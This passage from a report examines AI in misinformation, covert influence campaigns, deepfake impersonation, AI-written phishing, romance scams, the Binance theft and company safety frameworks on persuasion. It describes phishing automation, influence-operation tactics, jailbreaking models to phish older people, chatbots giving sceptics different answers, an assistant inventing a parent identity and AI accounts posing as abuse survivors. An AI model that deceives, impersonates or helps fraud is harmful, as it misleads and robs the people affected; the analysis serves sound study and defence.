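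The two accounts therefore draw the line between misinformation and disinformation in different places. Applied to false content, Carroll and colleagues' idea of intent depends on how a system behaves now, which outsiders can at least partly test. Fallis's idea of function depends on how the behaviour arose, and finding that out usually requires training records that only the company has. Two chatbots could give the same false answer in the same words, one because of a gap in its training text and the other because raters had believed similar answers during training. Only the second answer would be disinformation on Fallis's account, but a user could not tell them apart.

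By the intent test, both answers are misinformation, but the remedy depends on whether training rewarded them. Better sources can fix a gap in what a model has learned, but they won't help much with a chatbot that gives the right answer to sceptics and the wrong one to everyone else. Its developer has to change which answers raters approve, for instance by giving them the time and evidence to check.

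Misleading people can also start as an accident and become intentional later. Fallis argues that a source who sees that people have been misled often has a duty to correct them, and that if it has the chance and does nothing, the misleading is no longer an accident. A company that learns that its chatbot is telling patients to take a dangerous dose, and leaves the answer as it is, seems to meet that condition. A company that knows only that a small percentage of its chatbot's answers are wrong is more like *The Onion*'s editors, who can foresee that a few readers will believe their stories. Fallis does not consider such foresight enough to make something disinformation.

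## Disinformation: deliberate campaigns that use AI

Governments and hired firms now use AI in campaigns to mislead the public. AI has made parts of this work cheaper, but there is little evidence so far that it has helped them change many people's minds.

### What a covert campaign needs

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. The material is often false, but accurate material can serve the same purpose because the essential deception is about who is behind the campaign.

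A disinformation campaign needs content, accounts or organisations that look independent of whoever runs it, a way to distribute the content, and an audience that notices and trusts it. Producing the content used to take many people. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 working on the 2016 American election. At its height the team published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. Researchers still disagree about what effect the campaign had.

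AI reduces the cost of producing content more than it reduces a campaign's other costs. A model can write fluently in a language that the operator speaks badly. Campaigns have long posted one message word for word from many accounts, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. AI can now reword the message each time so that the posts look like the views of separate people, a tactic studied in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*.

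In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, says that generative AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell disinformation campaigns. Building an audience is harder to automate, because software that can run a thousand accounts still can't make anyone follow them.

### What the threat reports document

AI companies see some of these campaigns directly because the operators type requests into the companies' products. OpenAI publishes reports on the accounts it bans and usually rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far a campaign spreads. Few operations rate above a 1 or 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

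One low-rated operation, which resembled others from China, posted many comments on several platforms. OpenAI found that often the only replies came from other accounts in the same network. Another operation, Stop News, used an AI newsreader. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had reshared them or the media had cited them.

OpenAI exposed three more elaborate operations in August and October 2026. The first promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They used it mainly to write social media posts about the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of the website's articles and found that 34 were copied from other sites, sometimes under the wrong author's name. An article on migration,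 for example, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The copied articles made the institute look respectable, and it used its own "sovereignty index" to praise Russia and criticise Western countries.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes the other two. One, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, was a Russian operation in Latin America that mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators appear to have run a research organisation there through an invented manager, "Mia Clark". Its local staff didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI identified more than 60 of the organisation's articles, many of them original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

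Other parts of Dark Clark were cruder. The operators spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, they released another in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. They also claimed to have written to schools in Lima, posing as the education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

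The third operation, Bogus Bylines, came from Iran. It used seven invented journalists to offer articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States to real publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the earliest article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026.

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Measured reach | Rating (1 to 6) |
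|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting the website | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports, with some fake documents and audio scripts | Press stories, fact-checks and official denials | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines: articles | Improving articles and writing to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
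| Bogus Bylines: comments | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

The Iranian articles and comments offer the most useful comparison, because the same operators used the same tool for both. The comments had no ready audience and mostly failed to attract one, while the articles went to editors who already had readers. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told the broadcaster NPR that AI had helped the operators write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. So AI probably helped them get past the editors, and the outlets then supplied the audience. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, with those that got content into real media tending to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

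These ratings measure how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it. Official denials count as a sign of impact, but the Bolivian government's denial may have persuaded many people that the recording was fake. Johnson notes that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators' own claims of impact are even less reliable, since Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors that took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

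It is also unclear how much AI contributed. In most cases OpenAI did not see Dark Clark's operators use its models to create campaign content, though they may have used other companies' tools. OpenAI says that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. Large campaigns still seem to need many staff. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same person had asked it to edit status reports on a wider effort that OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

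### One propaganda site before and after AI

Threat reports can't show what a campaign would have achieved without AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, came closer by studying a site that adopted AI partway through. DC Weekly, part of a Russian operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September, it used a language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change partly because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one explaining that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, as instructed.

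The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before, excluding a quiet spell just before the change that would have made the increase look larger. The site also drew on a wider range of sources, and its articles dealt more often with guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

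Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 Americans to see whether quality had suffered. They used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

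This is good evidence that AI let the operators publish rewritten articles without making them less convincing. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase in output. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes inside the operation, and copying an article should take even less work than having a model rewrite it. AI may have helped increase output in other ways, since the operators also used it to score articles for importance and to translate Russian ones. But they may instead have decided to put more effort into the site.

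Most of the site's articles were other outlets' news with a new slant, so the figure of 2.4 does not mean that the site published 2.4 times as many lies. The main purpose of these articles was probably to make the site look genuine. The operators used the site to introduce far fewer invented stories, a little over a dozen, largely about corruption in Ukraine.

### Does more content change more minds?

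Those who worry most about AI disinformation point to cost and scale. DC Weekly's operators published more without any clear loss of quality, and in laboratory conversations AI persuades people better than experts do. One operator can also use AI to pose as many different people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Such personas could have an effect even if their posts persuade no one, because they give a false impression of what other people think. An influencer may well produce more of one kind of criticism if the audience for it seems to be growing.

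*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) gives the best-known argument on the other side. They mainly argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, using "misinformation" broadly to include deliberate falsehoods. False stories were already free and plentiful before generative AI, but the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active people, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, consumed most of them. More supply would not give this group much that it lacked, and everyone else's attention would still be limited.

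They also doubt that better-written falsehoods would make much difference, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the falsehoods. Reliable content is so much more common that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. AI may make personalised messages cheaper to write, but someone still has to pay to deliver them, and the evidence that tailoring makes political messages more persuasive is mixed.

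Later events have mostly supported this view. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. In September 2026, Simon still saw attention as the main obstacle.

Tadepalli adds evidence from the American midterm elections of 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since polls are wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Open advertising is also a poor guide to covert campaigns, for which Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report, from 2024. None of the five operations in that report rated above a 2, but OpenAI had published its ratings of 4 and 5 almost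 six weeks before Tadepalli's essay appeared.

The October operations expose a gap in the 2023 argument. If most people avoid bad information by sticking to established outlets, a campaign that gets a story into those outlets can still reach them. Low demand for misinformation also limits its reach less in an emergency. Someone in La Paz checking whether the taps will run tomorrow may find misinformation without looking for it. Most of Dark Clark's targets were in Latin America, whereas Simon, Altay and Mercier based their case mostly on rich democracies with competitive media and said the effects might be larger elsewhere.

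But fake recordings and planted articles are much older than language models, and these campaigns lacked access to an audience, as the sceptics would expect. There is fairly strong evidence against the concern about large numbers of cheap posts. It is much less clear whether AI will help more operators get false stories into trusted outlets.

Readership data could settle much of the dispute. Wack and colleagues knew how many articles DC Weekly published but not how many people read them, and they recruited the participants in their experiment. If the site's readership also rose 2.4 times after September 2023, that would suggest easily produced content can attract attention. If readership stayed level while the number of articles multiplied, attention would be limiting the site's reach.

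To find out whether a campaign changed readers' minds, researchers would need to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't. A platform might remove a network of false accounts in one region some weeks before another, so that researchers could survey people in both. A difference in beliefs would support those who worry about scale, and a precise estimate near zero would support the sceptics. OpenAI's figures can't replace such a study because they cover only operators who used its products and got caught, and so may leave out the most successful covert campaigns.

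### When believers repeat a lie

One of DC Weekly's invented stories was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The operators knew the story was false, so it was disinformation when they published it. Many who repeated it presumably believed it, so by the intent test they were spreading misinformation. Others may not have cared whether it was true. Sorting every post about the yachts by intent might yield a few items of disinformation and a very large amount of misinformation, all making the same claim.

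Chatbots can pass on planted stories too. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. Chatbots did much better against foreign propaganda in NPR's August 2026 test, but the two tests used different questions.

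People may also help a campaign in good faith before it has published anything. Dark Clark's researchers did honest work for an organisation without knowing who owned it. The operators said that some schools in Peru held events at their request and sent them photographs. The operators also used existing feelings. OpenAI says that the Peruvian story "both fed on, and fed into" historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles.

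Investigators therefore have trouble identifying disinformation from content alone. A post about Zelenskyy's yachts looks the same whether its author is a Russian operator or an angry taxpayer in Ohio. Fact-checking the post doesn't show which of them wrote it, and would clear much of the material in these operations, such as the Burke Institute's copied scholarship. Behaviour is usually easier to establish. Investigators can look for one group running supposedly separate accounts, or for people who hide their location and use invented names. OpenAI (2025) describes its own approach as focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions with a model. With this approach, a company also doesn't have to rule on every disputed political claim.

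The behavioural test misses people who mislead the public openly. A politician who knowingly repeats the yacht story under their own name is spreading disinformation, but there is no fake account to find. The test also misses open propaganda that may not deceive anyone. *Generative Propaganda*, a separate work from Wack's, reports interviews with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India. Many of them wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce the legal and reputational risks.

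AI makes some behavioural evidence harder to find. Identical wording used to be an easy sign that accounts were working together, but a model can now reword every post. However, using a company's chatbot leaves records with that company. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the rest of the operation. An operator who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer leaves no such records with an AI company.

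Even a successful investigation mostly affects the operators. After the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the people behind it quickly set up similar sites. Those who had believed the yacht story still needed a correction, just as they would have if a chatbot had made it up by mistake, and many may never have heard that it was a hoax.

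## Impersonation, phishing and fraud

The operators of DC Weekly invented journalists to change what Americans thought about Ukraine. A fraudster who invents a bank official usually just wants money, a password or access to a computer system. Both need people to be wrong about who is speaking, but in fraud that false belief is often the main reason the victim complies. If a payment order really comes from the chief executive, the employee is right to pay it. Employees don't expect such orders to come with an argument, so a fake one may be only one sentence long.

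The false identity takes several forms, which often overlap. An impersonator exploits the trust that a real person or organisation has earned. An invented persona has no existing reputation, so the fraudster has to give it a face, a job and a past. Phishing can use either kind of identity. In longer scams, the fraudster spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner before asking for anything.

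| Form | What the victim wrongly believes | What AI mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | A particular person or organisation is speaking | Copying a face or voice takes little skill |
| Invented persona | The speaker exists | Photographs, documents and fluent text are cheap in any major language |
| Phishing | The request is genuine | Tailoring each message costs almost nothing |
| Long scam | The relationship is real | One worker can keep up more conversations |

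The FBI lists similar uses, including fake social media profiles, cloned voices, identity documents, and videos of public figures or loved ones, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

Fraud, such as posing as a bank, always involves intent to deceive. Misinformation doesn't require it, because people can spread a false rumour by mistake. In this respect, fraud is at least as different from misinformation as anything else in the category.

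### The video call at Arup

The best-known case of AI impersonation happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but was then invited to a video conference and saw and heard fakes of the finance chief and several other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

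Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The police believed that the fraudsters had made the footage beforehand from public recordings of the real people. The police said there was little real conversation on the call. The fraudsters asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave orders, ended the call and sent further instructions by text message.

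If the police were right, AI supplied convincing likenesses, and the fraud didn't need it to hold a conversation. The rest was an old confidence trick, with a secret deal to explain the unusual request and a senior person to discourage questions.

The employee's initial suspicion was correct. Someone who distrusts a message will often look for confirmation from people they know, and the video call seemed to provide it from several at once. A fact-checker could not have helped much, because the secret transaction left nothing public to check. A call to the finance chief on a number the employee already had would probably have exposed the fraud within minutes.

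### Trials of AI-written phishing

Researchers can measure phishing more directly than most kinds of manipulation, by sending emails to volunteers and counting who clicks. In 2023, AI was the weaker writer. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, found that emails written by GPT drew far fewer clicks than emails made with an expert method. A year later the gap had closed, in a trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target.)

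| Emails | Clicked, 2023 study | Clicked, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (control group) | 19–28% | 12% |
| Expert, without AI | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI combined with human expertise | 43–81% | 56% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since even the ordinary emails did worse in 2024. The better comparison is between the rows of each study.

Most of the 101 people in the 2024 trial came from universities. They had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and learned the trial's real purpose afterwards. An AI system looked up each person online, wrote a profile, and wrote and sent an email, all without human help. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 per cent. Everyone in the human expert's group received the same email, which the expert had written to invite them to join interdisciplinary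 research projects.

The AI's emails were much more personal than the expert's, but people clicked on them no more often. When asked why they had trusted the email, about 40 per cent of those in the AI groups mentioned its personal content, compared with about 20 per cent in the expert's group. Personal details may have reassured people without changing what they did, which would fit the small effect of tailoring in political persuasion. But the expert's email was already well suited to an audience of students and researchers.

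The clearest difference was in cost. The researchers timed themselves doing the AI's work for four targets, and it took about 34 minutes per target. The AI did it for roughly four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. That estimate depends on how many clicks lead to money, which the trial did not measure. It counted a click as a success, but someone who clicks may still not enter a password.

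The "on par with experts" finding is also imprecise, because each group had about 25 people. Two groups with the same click rate in this study could easily differ by 20 points or more in a larger one. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

Older adults are a more worrying target for phishing, since Americans over 60 reported about $7.7 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers and compromised 11 per cent of them, or about 12 people, which is a high rate for a message that costs a few cents. The university trial's higher rate of 54 per cent doesn't show that older people are more careful, because the emails and the volunteers were different, and the volunteers' email habits may have been too. The 11 per cent by itself also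 doesn't show whether a human writer would have done better.

AI can also help with defence. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten, too many for most offices, would still have a fair chance of flagging none of the 18.

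A good phishing email can be word for word the same as an honest one, and Heiding and colleagues point out that only the sender's intentions separate them. An invitation to collaborate on a research project is harmless if the project exists. An AI company that wants its model to refuse phishing requests has the same problem as someone classifying a fake news story from a screenshot. A model that refused every request for an email that could be used for phishing would be useless for writing ordinary business email.

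### Scams that take weeks

Romance-baiting is much slower than phishing, where an email has to work in a few seconds. The scammer contacts a stranger, builds a friendship or romance over weeks, and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers, and most of those were trafficking survivors whom crime syndicates had forced to do the work.

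The work is highly organised. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87 per cent made first contact with victims or built their trust, using scripts and invented characters. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men wouldn't ask much about it. Once a victim trusted the character, senior staff took over and extracted the money.

All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat so far. None described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage alone. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers found their subjects through charities and survivor networks, so the interviews can't establish how common each practice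 is across the industry. But they are good evidence that by then AI was a routine tool in these operations and had not replaced the people.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether it could. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two new acquaintances, one a person and the other an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online. Both acquaintances followed a plan adapted from real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the relationships platonic. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

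Volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent installed its app, compared with 18 per cent for the human partner. They sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". In the political experiments, the AI's advantage was probably the amount of information it could supply. Here it was more likely the attention it gave volunteers, though a model's ability to keep replying at length may explain both advantages.

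The result is suggestive, but the trial was very small, and the percentages correspond to ten and four people. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have had more use for the AI's suggestion. The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. Agreeing to try an app in a university study is also very different from handing over one's savings.

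The stronger finding is that three widely used moderation tools flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. They missed them because messages such as questions about someone's day are harmless individually, and the deception lies in who is sending them and what that person will later want.

Victims of long scams can also spread the scammers' false claims in good faith. The scammers often show people early gains on the fake platform, and sometimes let them withdraw real money. A victim who then recommends the platform to a sister is spreading misinformation, much like the people who believed and repeated the story about Zelenskyy's yachts.

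### Invented people without a fraud

A false identity can serve ordinary persuasion as well as theft. The clearest example is the covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit from late 2024 to early 2025. Nobody lost money, and the arguments were about the usual subjects of online debate. But the AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments while posing as people, and some claimed personal experience relevant to the argument. One posed as a rape victim, another as a counsellor for victims of abuse, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

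These identities were part of the evidence. When someone argues about sexual violence as a survivor, readers reasonably give their testimony weight because it seems to come from a person who would know. Readers can examine the argument and reject it, as rational persuasion requires, but they have no way to check the experience the commenter claims. Without the invented identity, the same comment might have been a fair attempt to persuade.

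The experiment doesn't show how much the false identities added to the AI's persuasiveness. The researchers varied how the AI adapted its comments to the reader and the forum, but they did not randomly assign whether it used an invented life story, so its high success rate could have come mostly from its arguments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry from users the researchers decided not to publish it formally. A follow-up that separates the effect of the false identities from that of the arguments is therefore unlikely to come from the same group.

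Most false personas are created deliberately, but chatbots can produce one by accident. In April 2024, Meta's AI assistant replied to a question in a Facebook group for New York parents by claiming that it had a child at a local school. Apparently nobody had told it to say this, and similar claims are common in text written by parents. The assistant was labeled as AI, so few people can have believed it. Without the label, the reply would have given the group a false identity, though nobody meant to deceive them. This is misinformation about the speaker, and it is closer to a wrong tax deadline than to the impersonation of Arup's finance chief.

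### How much of the loss involves AI

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reached $20.9 billion in 2025, the latest year with annual figures. That was 26 per cent more than the year before, and fraud accounted for 85 per cent of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Actual losses are probably higher, since some victims don't report them.

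Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's address or number) drew the most complaints, 191,561 out of about a million, or 19 per cent. But they are not among the ten crime types with the largest losses on IC3's list, which ends with card and cheque fraud at $282 million, so they account for less than 2 per cent of the money lost. A likely reason is that phishing is often only the first step. If a stolen password leads to a false invoice, the loss will tend to be recorded under another crime type.

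Several of the costlier headings normally involve a false identity:

- Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier to redirect a company's payments: $3 billion
- False technical or customer support: $2.1 billion
- Romance and other confidence scams: $929 million
- Posing as a government official: $798 million

Together they come to about $6.8 billion, or a third of all reported losses. People lost another $8.6 billion to investment scams, many of which, like romance-baiting, begin with a scammer befriending the victim under a false identity.

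The FBI reported AI-related complaints separately for the first time, and counted 22,364 of them with losses of $893 million. That is 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. These figures don't isolate AI's contribution, and could understate or overstate it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains that they cover complaints that referred to AI, and the FBI warns that they may be too low. A victim can sometimes tell that a voice was cloned but will rarely know that a model translated the messages. Some people may also mention AI because the fraudster was selling shares in a nonexistent AI company. Even where a fraudster did use AI, the fraud might have worked without it.

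The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The mix of crimes could explain the whole difference, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes fraud more effective. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the average loss in investment scams, with or without AI, was about $118,000.

### Why phishing has no fixed place

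Lists of risks put phishing in different categories because a single attack passes through several stages. An email deceives a person, a stolen password opens a network, and money leaves an account. A list sorted by how people are influenced will put phishing near manipulation, one sorted by the attacker's aim will put it under fraud, and one sorted by what happens to computers will put it under cyberattacks. The MIT repository mostly places it under fraud, and NIST places it under information security. The FBI sorts by more than one criterion, so its list includes both phishing (a method) and data breaches (a result), and one attack could fit either.

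Each way of classifying these attacks is useful to somebody. A security team can filter email and limit what a stolen password opens, while a bank can delay a suspicious transfer. Researchers who study cyberattacks have good reason to include phishing, since by some estimates that Heiding and colleagues cite, more than 70 per cent of attacks involve social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security. But calling a fraud a cyberattack can mislead. Better passwords would not have prevented the loss at Arup, whose chief information officer, Rob Greig, later said that the fraud was hardly a cyberattack because nobody had broken into the company's systems.

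Marchal and colleagues label tactic and goal separately, which avoids having to choose between them. The Zurich experiment then counts as false identity used for persuasion, and a phishing email that steals a password counts as deception used to gain access, whatever the thief later does with the password.

### The Binance theft

The largest recent case went through all of these stages. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. According to Binance's initial account, reported in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), in June an engineer downloaded a software tool that the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the case said an advertisement had placed the false version above the real one in search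 results. Binance noticed the problem and replaced the engineer's computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that store the currency.

In September, another engineer was looking for a new job and interviewed for one that seemed genuine. The process included a video meeting with the chief executive of a company that didn't exist. Afterwards, the engineer downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they began moving money, and were still taking it nearly four hours after the first transfer.

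Binance founder Changpeng Zhao responded that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees about this case. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the internal AI tool was the only new element. The fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials were all standard techniques, he says, and "none of it required a model".

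Segal seems to be right that the hackers didn't need AI. An actor could have played the chief executive, and warnings about sham job interviews are years old. But the hackers may still have used a model to write messages or prepare for the interview, and Zhao's remark could be true of hacking in general even if it explains little about this theft. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but this seems a weak reason to discount the argument, because Segal advises against relying on detection. A fake employer can look exactly like a real one, so it is safer never to run a stranger's code on a work computer.

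The sham interview also gave its target a reason to keep quiet. As Segal points out, an employee who suspects that such an interview is fake can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job. Segal has no evidence that this caused any delay at Binance, but employees at any company would face the same problem. Embarrassment may also keep victims of romance scams quiet. People misled by an honest mistake seldom have as much to hide, so impersonation may go unreported for longer than wrong answers do.

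The hijacked AI tool fits poorly in a category about persuasion. The interview deceived a person, but the tool was software that the hackers reached through that person's computer. If it accepted their instructions as an employee's, that was a failure of access control, not of anyone's judgment. Most people would still call the affair an AI incident. The theft was about seven times as large as all the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for 2025, so a database that counted it as AI fraud would show a very large rise in 2026, mostly because of a trick that needed no AI.

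## Which of these risks company safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous capabilities it looks for in new models and what it will do if it finds one. It normally covers a risk only if the possible harm passes a stated threshold. The $6.3 billion Binance theft was large enough to meet one company's written definition of severe harm, but very few frauds are that large. The threshold depends on how bad the result could be, regardless of whether the content is false or anyone meant to deceive, so it ignores most of what distinguishes misinformation from phishing or propaganda.

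OpenAI tracked persuasion in its safety framework from 2023 until April 2025, when it dropped the category. In May 2026 it listed part of that risk again, as "harmful manipulation", in a separate document. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. Neither company's framework has a category for misinformation.

### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four categories of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act autonomously. OpenAI planned to rate its models from low to critical in each category. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing one only if every rating was high or below.

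| Persuasion rating | What the model's content can match or do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuades as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Persuades as well as typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person | Would help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams |
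| High | Persuades as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could help someone control states, extract secrets or interfere with democracy |

OpenAI reasoned that strongly persuasive content is rare because it takes a lot of human work, and that a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

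The ratings don't depend on whether a model's claims are true or how it persuades people. A model that used sound evidence to persuade a country to accept vaccination would rate as high as one that used lies to persuade it of a conspiracy theory. Only the critical level, which involves persuading people to act against their own interests, comes close to describing manipulation, since good reasons seldom lead people to do that. But OpenAI also put its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, and it expected medium-rated models to help people who send spear phishing emails. It also mentioned phishing under cybersecurity.

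By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Models rated medium could be released, but a model rated high could not be unless safeguards lowered its rating. The definition of "high" was therefore important, but it relied on a vague comparison to a "country-wide change agent". That phrase suggests someone with a national following, which a test of a model's conversation can't measure. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI out-persuades champion debaters in typed conversation, but this doesn't show that a model meets the definition.

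The critical level is easier to compare with the evidence. In the same experiments, the AI persuaded slightly under half of the people who had opposed a policy to support it. That is well short of "almost anyone", and supporting a policy is very different from acting against one's own interests.

### The criteria that persuasion failed

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version and left persuasion out. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

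1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario reaches OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
4. Net new: people could not have brought about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale or cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

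OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version used the same financial threshold for catastrophic risk, with the severe harm or death of "many individuals" as the alternative, and it still tracked persuasion. So a higher financial threshold doesn't explain the removal of persuasion.

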